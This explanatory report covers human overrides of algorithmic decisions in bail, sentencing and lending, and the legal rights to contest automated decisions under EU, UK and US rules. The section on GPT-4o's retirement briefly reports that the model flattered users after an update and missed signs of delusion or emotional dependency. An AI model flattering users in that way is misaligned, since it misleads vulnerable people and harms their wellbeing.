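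Imai and colleagues' early counts for new crimes are an example. With the tool, A was 202 and B was 503, so A − B was −31.8% of cases. Without it, A was 211 and B was 494, so A − B was −30.0%. The tool therefore lowered the error rate by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so the change was not statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant change for any of the three outcomes.

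The judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations alone would have been. Following every recommendation would have led to many more cases of unnecessary cash bail and more errors overall in predicting new violent crime. The results therefore give some support for letting people disagree with a tool, but none for the idea that seeing its output improves their decisions. These are interim results from a single county and cover the first 12 months of a 30-month trial.

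### The minority of judges who beat an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests how well individual judges use overrides, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant, 54% of recommendations to detain one, and 18% of all recommendations.

A judge may override simply because she prefers to release more people, which does not show whether she predicts behaviour well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

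difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 17% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 15%, her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The judge detained some of those low-risk defendants, so the researchers have to estimate the 15% from other judges' results, as in a leniency design. If judges who release 80% of the low-risk group see 13% misconduct, and judges who release 90% see 14%, a straight line through these points gives 15% for releasing everyone in the group.

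On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These shares rely on the extrapolation. With no assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, as did counting only one type of misconduct.

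The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to stand out for how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges paid too much attention to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and not enough to aggravating factors in the defendant's file. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

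The Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the tool, may not contradict these results, because the two studies make different comparisons. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%, so much of the tool's poor result could come from too strict a threshold. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant. A lender whose officers keep making lenient overrides should likewise check whether its threshold is wrong before concluding that the officers predict default better than the champion.

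Studies of other professions are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations hired worse employees. Abaluck and others found that most departures from treatment guidelines for patients with an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. However, Finkelstein and others found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. The MASAI screening trial, in which radiologists could see the AI's output, had better results.

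### Overrides that serve another purpose

An override that makes predictions less accurate may still be what the decision-maker intended. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines Virginia, where courts began to use risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

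Young defendants benefited most from the judges' discretion. They tend to have high risk scores because age predicts reoffending well, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation, the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A reviewer who assessed overrides only by predictive accuracy would classify many of these lenient decisions as mistakes, although the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and still decided that a 19-year-old deserved another chance.

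Judges used their discretion to show leniency more often to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with high scores. Racial gaps in sentencing grew in the courts where the tool had most influence, though the study found no such effect statewide. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. An organisation therefore has to decide which purposes an override may serve before it can judge whether its staff use overrides well.

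### Time, authority and blame

The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied could override for any reason but had little time. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They still overrode often, so a lack of time does not necessarily stop people from intervening, though it does limit what they can learn about a defendant first.

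People with full authority to override a model may still hesitate if doing so exposes them to blame. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A recommendation can shift some of that blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, which fits the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame if the decision turned out badly.

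Public pressure can discourage lenient overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a re-election vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. A lender that disciplines officers for each default after a lenient override can expect fewer such overrides, including good ones.

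### Over-reliance

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a model's output when one's own judgement or other evidence would have led to a better decision. The argument for overrides depends on people noticing the model's errors, but a person who trusts the output does not look for them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people often rely readily on algorithmic advice, contrary to the common belief that they distrust it.

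A recommendation can sway judges even when the underlying risk hardly changes. In Virginia, defendants who scored just low enough for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This is not necessarily over-reliance, since a judge may reasonably follow a guideline in a borderline case. Virginia's judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research on courts has not found over-reliance so far.

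Reliance can change with practice, and most trials miss this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took such changes into account. They separate the effect into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

For example, an alert might prevent 5 errors per 100 cases when a doctor first uses it. After six months, she may have stopped checking patients who trigger no alert, which adds 8 errors per 100 cases. The net effect is 3 more errors per 100 cases, but a one-week trial would have shown an improvement. Frequent false alarms can instead lead her to dismiss every alert out of habit. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares a person who loses the tool after long use with one who never had it.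 If this effect is harmful, switching the model off in an emergency leaves the work to people who are out of practice.

A lender cannot detect over-reliance from the number of overrides alone, because an officer who never overrides the model may be using a very good one. The lender can also measure vigilance with the old applications it mixes in to detect fatigue, if the model got some of them wrong.

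### Rules for staff overrides

Many organisations ask employees who override the model to pick a reason code from a short list. The most useful codes separate a new fact ("employer confirmed by telephone") from a different opinion about the same facts. Suppose staff record confirmed income as the reason for 60 lenient overrides and a good impression of the applicant as the reason for another 40. If 3 borrowers in the first group and 8 in the second default, the default rates are 5% and 20%, a difference that the overall rate of 11% doesn't show. Codes are less informative if busy staff always pick the first one on the list, so the lender should compare a sample of them with the files.

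A second sign-off requires a colleague or supervisor to confirm the override. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers needed a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the algorithm. They recommended a departure in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. The study does not show whether the approval step caused this imbalance, but such a step could easily contribute to one. If the lender requires a second signature only for approvals, a hurried officer will find it easier to refuse.

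A limit on the override rate is easy to enforce but crude. The hiring research gives it some support, since managers who overrode more did worse. Among the bail judges, however, the best and the weakest overrode at similar rates, so a limit would have restricted both. An officer who has reached her limit may also overstate an applicant's income so that the model approves the loan, which keeps the override out of the statistics and puts a false figure into the data for the next challenger. It is safer to treat an unusual rate as a reason to review the officer's files. If officers override 5% of decisions on average, one who handles 600 would be expected to override about 30, give or take 5, so either 50 overrides or none would justify a review.

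Staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in laboratory studies people predicted reoffending considerably worse when they got no immediate feedback. But the weaker judges' reaction to violent crimes by other defendants suggests that news of a single dramatic failure can do harm. An officer will learn more from a quarterly summary of all her overrides, compared with the outcomes the champion predicted. Managers should be careful about ranking people on such figures, because even with about 600 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues found their estimates generally too imprecise to judge individuals reliably.

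When the same fault affects many cases, correcting them one by one is too slow. If a supplier's data feed suddenly reports every income as zero, an officer needs a stop control that halts automated decisions until someone fixes the feed. The control is usable only if the lender has planned what happens next. The lender receives over 300 applications a day, and nobody will want to stop the champion if five officers must then decide them all by hand. Queuing the applications, or switching to an old champion that still works, makes stopping less disruptive. The lender should also practise using the control, so that staff know who may use it and what it stops.

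### When an override can serve as a label

An override records what a person decided, which may differ from the true outcome. If a loan officer rejects an applicant the model approved, the label should be left blank, because recording "default" would train the next model to copy the officer's opinion. In content moderation, the moderator's judgement is the label, and it is more trustworthy if a second moderator reaches the same answer without seeing the first decision or the model's output.

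If a developer treats moderators' final decisions as labels, any champion error that the moderators do not override counts as a right answer. Suppose the champion is right about 900 of 1,000 posts, and moderators correct 40 of its 100 errors and make none of their own. The champion then scores 96%, while a perfect challenger scores only 94% because it disagrees with the 60 wrong labels. The more the moderators over-rely on the champion, the harder it becomes for a better model to replace it. A random audit corrects this too, but only if the moderators do not see the champion's output.

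Copying people's decisions can still be useful when those decisions are inconsistent. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The model did better than the weaker judges, probably because it left out the noise in their decisions, but worse than the best judges, whose advantage came from facts it did not have. Before training on overrides, the lender should therefore add the new facts behind them to its data.

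### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. For systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

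Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover the conditions for a useful override fairly well. But they set no standard for how often overrides must be right, so a bank could have all the required controls even if its officers' overrides were as poor as those of the weaker bail judges. Article 14 concerns the people who supervise the system and does not itself give applicants a right to human review.

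These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay in June. According to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026), the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the lender's champion, from 2 December 2027, and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the extensions do not change the substance of the Act's risk-based framework.

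### Letting people adjust a forecast

People may also be more willing to use a model if they can override it. In 2015, the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. In later experiments, published in 2018 as *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own predictions and those of an imperfect statistical model. Participants chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that participants cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

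Allowing only small adjustments also limits the damage. If the lender lets officers move the champion's estimate by up to 2 percentage points, they can change the decision only for applications scored between 8% and 12%. If the champion's estimate is right, changing the decision at either end of that range costs an average of 20 dollars per application. But the lender would still have to allow full overrides for new facts, because adding 2 points to the risk is not enough when an officer learns that an applicant has forged a payslip. The participants in these experiments also made their forecasts for a small payment and did not have to answer to a manager for a bad loan, as a loan officer might.

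### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that there was no transition period and that old conversations switched automatically to a version of GPT-5. Users could no longer choose GPT-4o themselves, so they had to persuade OpenAI to restore it.

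Within a day, after many users objected, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. GPT-5 remained the default, so OpenAI had restored the old champion as an option rather than rolling back the challenger.

The objections concerned more than accuracy. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, quotes users who had built work routines around GPT-4o, disliked GPT-5's manner or resented losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the wider Keep4o movement by theme. About 30% described experiences with GPT-4o or views of how OpenAI had handled the matter. Other posts discussed notice periods, replacements and the right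 to choose a model. The posts show what the objectors cared about, but not how many users shared their views.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, but that it had since added ways to adjust the personality of newer models and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because the model was no longer the default and free users could not select it. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman. This time OpenAI went ahead, though it let business and education customers keep using the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring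 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

Some later retirements came with more warning. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Large organisations and universities can also turn on some older models for a limited period, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. This temporary access gives people time to find where the new model fails at their own tasks, without obliging the company to run every old model indefinitely.

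Users are good judges of whether a model suits their writing or work, but they may not recognise its other faults. GPT-4o flattered users after an April 2025 update, and shortly before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Someone who depends on a chatbot's approval would find these faults hard to notice and may be among the keenest to keep the model. The number of people who return to an old model is therefore useful evidence of lost features and broken routines, but not of which model is safer.

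## The right to contest an automated decision

A loan officer who thinks the champion model is wrong can override it, but an applicant can only ask the lender to change its decision. The law determines whether the lender has to respond, and the applicant's chance of success depends largely on the evidence she can get.

### Contesting, explanation, recourse and complaint

To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and that the organisation should change it. An appeal is a request that makes this argument. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because her file shows 9,000 dollars of debt, and sends her a letter giving this reason. The letter is an explanation. If she argues that she had already repaid the debt when she applied, she is contesting the decision. Objecting only that the letter came late would be a complaint, and paying off part of the debt before applying again would be recourse.

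Recourse accepts the decision and looks for the easiest way to get a different one next time:

minimise cost(x → x′), provided that the model approves x′

Here x stands for the applicant's current facts, x′ for her changed ones, and the cost measures how hard the change would be. Lenders can present the answer as a counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved you if your debt had been 5,000 dollars". The search has to exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming three years younger. It also has to account for facts that change together. For example, moving to a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets her time with her employer.

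### What makes a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines contesting by comparing the actual decision with two ideals. Y is 1 if the loan applicant would repay, X stands for the true facts about her, and τ is the probability of repayment that the lender requires, 90% in the hypothetical case.

| Decision | Approve if |
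|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Y = 1 |
| Best use of the facts | P(Y = 1 given X) > τ |
| Actual decision | The model's estimate from the recorded facts > τ |

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the first row and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second. Among 100 refused applicants with a true default risk of 20%, 80 would have repaid, so 80 refusals are normatively wrong. All 100 refusals are still epistemically right, because the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and these applicants have only an 80% chance. None of the 80 can prove that they would have repaid. At most, they can offer evidence that the model did not use, such as a signed employment contract.

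Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability from the applicant's position, as providing information that a person can use to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. The information has to meet only a "triggering standard", which means showing a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. The stricter "overturn standard" requires proof that the decision should change.

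### Three refused applicants

Suppose the lender refuses Ana, whose file contains the missed payments of someone with the same name. The champion scores her at 22%, but would score her at 6% with the right record. If the model is otherwise sound, her refusal is epistemically contestable. It is also contestable in Huang and Grote's sense if the lender gives her information that reveals the mistake. A counterfactual explanation may not reveal it, since the lender could truthfully tell her that a higher income would have been enough for approval. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and safer to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

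Badr's record is accurate. The champion scores him at 12%, but would have scored him at 9% if he had been born in the country. If people born abroad do default more often, 12% may be a good estimate, and the refusal is not epistemically contestable. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that people can also object on ethical grounds, but deliberately leave those out of their analysis. For Huang and Grote, a decision clearly warrants review if it depends on a fact the lender had no right to use, so their definition covers discrimination better.

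Chloe's record is also accurate, the champion scores her at 30% using only acceptable facts, and she would have defaulted. She has no grounds to overturn the refusal under either definition, and advice on recourse would help her more. But she still needs a way to contest the refusal, because nobody can tell her case from Ana's until someone checks the files.

### Whether an explanation is enough

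Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a lender refuses a man who earns $30,000, and its software reports that it would have approved an otherwise identical applicant who earns $29,000. A lower income should not help, so at least one of the two decisions looks wrong. But the mistake could be the hypothetical approval rather than his refusal. The explanation shows only that the model makes an error near his case, and most models make some errors. The researchers prove similar limits for LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple formula, and for Anchors, which looks for a few facts that almost guarantee the output.

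Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes the more practical argument that a woman who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check the calculation or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes with an outcome, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those without it won 1 of 11. In four cases the organisation had given a detailed explanation but no such evidence, and all four challenges failed.

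These figures do not show that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier to get evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart was also the only person who classified the cases, and the paper's tables give slightly different counts of lost cases. Six claims against online platforms failed despite full access to the evidence, because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

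Huang and Grote reply that the right counterfactual can be strong evidence. If Badr learns that the lender would have approved him had he been born in the country, he has good reason to demand a review. Part of the disagreement comes from the different standards for reviewing a decision and reversing it. An error somewhere nearby does not justify a reversal, but it might justify a second look. But a very low standard for review would be expensive. If the lender gave a 20-dollar review to all 3,000 people it refuses each month, the reviews would cost 60,000 dollars, about a sixth of its profit.

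Badr also has to receive that counterfactual, and the lender has no incentive to send it. Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the lender can send a harmless one instead. Sending all the relevant ones is hard because a model might change its answer only if two facts changed together, for example if an applicant were both white and male. With k yes-or-no facts that should not affect the decision, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three facts and 1,023 for ten.

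Freiesleben and colleagues suggest using disagreement among equally good models as another kind of evidence. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, with the same methods and data but different arbitrary choices, and 35 of them would approve an applicant. Then 65 are wrong if approval is correct and 35 are wrong if refusal is correct, so a model picked at random from this group has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. This is a better argument for human review than for automatic approval, because it does not show which answer is right.

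### Testing a decision with altered inputs

An applicant could test her own counterfactuals instead of waiting for the lender to choose one. Stewart proposes a right to do this after any harmful decision in which an algorithm played a material part. The person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her file. The organisation would return the score for each version without disclosing the model.

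In Stewart's example, a hiring program scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. She could also appeal if her ranking changed by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 points if she was near the threshold, or if at least three altered inputs fit a known pattern of discrimination. None of these grounds automatically reverses the decision.

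The test must use the model that made the decision. If the hypothetical lender has since promoted a challenger, it has to keep the old champion in working order, as it would for a rollback.

For Ana, a test would show that the missed payments decided her case, but she would still have to prove that they were not hers. Badr's test would work only if the model uses his place of birth directly. If the model infers his birthplace from his neighbourhood, changing the birthplace would have no effect. People may also not know what to test. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected after personality tests and might not have realised that his illness was relevant to the results. They recommend case workers who can suggest useful questions, but this would make the process more expensive.

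### Gaming and trade secrets

One objection is that applicants would learn what to write next time. Stewart replies that the limit of 50 queries prevents people from working out how the model decides, and that housing investigators in the US have used test applicants since 1968 despite similar worries. But applicants can share results, which weakens the limit. If all 3,000 people refused in a month used every query, they would have 150,000 answers between them. The risk is greatest for facts that nobody verifies, since lying about income would still fail if the lender checks payslips. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are usually better placed to exploit such knowledge.

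Organisations could cheat too, by making the model behave better in tests than in real decisions, as carmakers did with exhaust emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

A second objection is that the answers could reveal a trade secret. In a logistic regression, each exact probability gives one linear equation in the weights. A model with 29 numerical inputs has 30 unknown weights, so 30 well-chosen queries, well within Stewart's limit, could reveal the whole formula. Larger models are harder to copy. The lender could return only "approve" or "refuse", but applicants could then no longer detect score changes too small to alter the decision. Huang and Grote accept that privacy also requires a limit on queries, although each query removed makes useful evidence harder to find.

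### Article 22 and the rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article does not specify what evidence the person should receive or what counts as a successful challenge.

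In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that supplied scores but left lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to a credit bureau even when another company refuses the loan.

A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.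 The ruling supports a kind of counterfactual explanation, but does not give people a right to run their own tests.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking Article 22 by automatically blocking drivers whom its system suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, says that no human took part in the decisions. Uber disputes this and plans to appeal, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says its policies include human reviews.

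In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, and the right to contest would remain. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position then, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 stays in force until an agreed final text takes effect.

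### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a person made the final decision, but neither article entitles anyone to a new decision.

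Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical use until the delayed rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day it takes effect. Workers can also ask for a review of decisions that an automated system only supported. The platform must reply within two weeks, and if it has infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or pay compensation.

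### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision. The main exception is sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which is still more tightly restricted.

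The safeguards in Article 22C of the UK's amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) require an organisation to tell people about automated decisions made about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the decision. In its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says a refused borrower might need to know which data the system used, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified. General information in a privacy notice is not enough. The organisation must act on a challenge within a month, or within three if the case is complex.

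Ana could use all four safeguards in one letter by pointing out the false record, enclosing her own, asking for a person to look at it and demanding a new decision. Badr could argue that his birthplace should not count, and Chloe could ask for a review that would probably confirm her refusal.

A separate duty to handle data protection complaints began on 19 June 2026, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes. Organisations must make it easy to complain, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it without undue delay and report the outcome. The duty covers breaches of data protection law, whether or not they involve an automated decision. An applicant who was refused a loan can therefore succeed in a complaint about late information without getting the refusal overturned.

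### Credit notices and California's rules

In the United States, lenders must generally tell applicants within 30 days whether they have approved a loan, and give the specific reasons for a refusal or explain how to get them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors, which the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. These rights apply whether a human or a model refused the loan. They could help Ana correct her file, but they do not oblige the lender to reconsider. Stewart points out that an applicant told of a "high debt-to-income ratio" cannot test whether correcting a disputed debt would change the result.

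California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses must give notice, explain on request how they used the system, and let people opt out. They can refuse an opt-out if they offer an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Much of a lender's data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

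### A reviewer who approves 200 cases an hour

Several of these rights disappear if a person took a real part in the decision.

| Rules | Apply if a person took a real part? | Main right |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Human intervention and contest |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No | Information, representations, human intervention and contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Explanation |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Reasons and a review |
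| US credit notices | Yes | Reasons and correction of credit records |
| California's rules | No | Opt-out or human appeal |

Suppose the lender has an officer who confirms 200 of the champion's refusals an hour, or one every 18 seconds. UK law calls a decision solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". It sets no minimum review time, but it requires considering how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes credit scoring. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the officer needs the training to understand the output, the authority to change it and the relevant data. She must use these in every applicant's case, not just a sample, before the decision takes effect.

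Reviews that average 18 seconds could still be very different. If the officer spends 10 seconds on each of 190 files, she has almost three minutes for each of the other 10. Those 10 could qualify as human decisions, while the 190 are probably automated. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the same pattern in recruitment. A manager has been taught to review every candidate but only glances at those whom the software marks red. Although a person clicked the button, the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

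An officer's speed does not by itself show whether her review is meaningful. She might need only 18 seconds to see that an applicant is under 18, but that is too short to weigh someone's income, debts and employment. Her override rate is not conclusive either, but her decisions on the old applications that the lender mixes in to measure vigilance could help. If she confirms nearly all of those with obvious mistakes, her review is not meaningful, regardless of her job description.

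A proper review may cost less than lenders fear. At 200 an hour, the officer reviews the month's 3,000 refusals in 15 hours. Spending three minutes on each would take 150 hours, roughly the monthly hours of one full-time employee. But Article 22 would then no longer cover the lender's decisions, and applicants would lose the right to contest them under that article, even though officers also make mistakes, as the bail judges' overrides showed. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem by giving people a review even when a human was involved in the decision.

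Under EU law after the SCHUFA ruling, a credit bureau's score might still fall under Article 22 even when a careful bank officer reviews it, if the bank relies heavily on the score. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a lender that builds and uses its own champion model. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

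### The dispute over the UK and EU changes

Businesses see the UK change as an opportunity. *UK data reforms unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, says it opens new strategic options for using AI. The change could also help applicants, because a company that can lawfully automate decisions can admit to it and offer the safeguards. A ban on most automated decisions gives the company a reason to pay someone to click "confirm" and call the result human. However, the ICO found that most employers it examined still believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, although the evidence often suggested otherwise.

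The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the reform removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data are involved. Unlike a ban, a right to contest helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. Ministers can also decide by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval, so a later government could narrow or widen the protection. The privacy group EPIC has told the ICO that limiting its guidance to solely automated decisions leaves a loophole for decisions in which a human merely presses a button.

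The safeguards also depend on enforcement. In June 2026, critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The ICO's guidance was still a draft when the consultation on it closed in May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

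In the EU, the dispute over Article 22 is about the word "necessary". The Commission wants to make clear that a lender may automate a contract decision even if a loan officer could also make it. Otherwise the exception would hardly ever apply, since a person can make almost any lending decision, though more slowly. The objection is that automation could then count as necessary whenever it is convenient. The change might be small for the hypothetical lender's applicants, because the lender can already ask for explicit consent and would still have to let them contest a refusal. It would matter more to applicants who do not consent, since the lender could automate their decisions without it. Business groups also have complaints about the wider package. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), argues that the Council is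 retreating from simplifying the GDPR.

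## How appeal and complaint channels work

Ana has a strong case because the missed payments in her file belong to someone else. Whether she gets the loan depends largely on the appeal channel, and the law leaves most of that channel's design to the lender.

### One refused loan, step by step

The lender first sends a notice of refusal, and it decides whether the notice explains how to appeal. If the instructions are only on a separate web page, many people will never find them. If the notice goes to an old address, the applicant's time to appeal may run out before they hear about the refusal.

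The reasons can be general or specific. "Poor payment history" would only puzzle Ana, who has never missed a payment, but the name of the bank and the dates would show her that the record isn't hers. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. A person may get no reasons, get reasons but no evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face a reviewer who follows no clear standard, or win and still get no correction. Lack of evidence was the main obstacle in about three-quarters of the 168 disputes, and lack of reasons in only 7%. But the 7% is probably too low, because people who never learn why a lender refused them seldom go to court.

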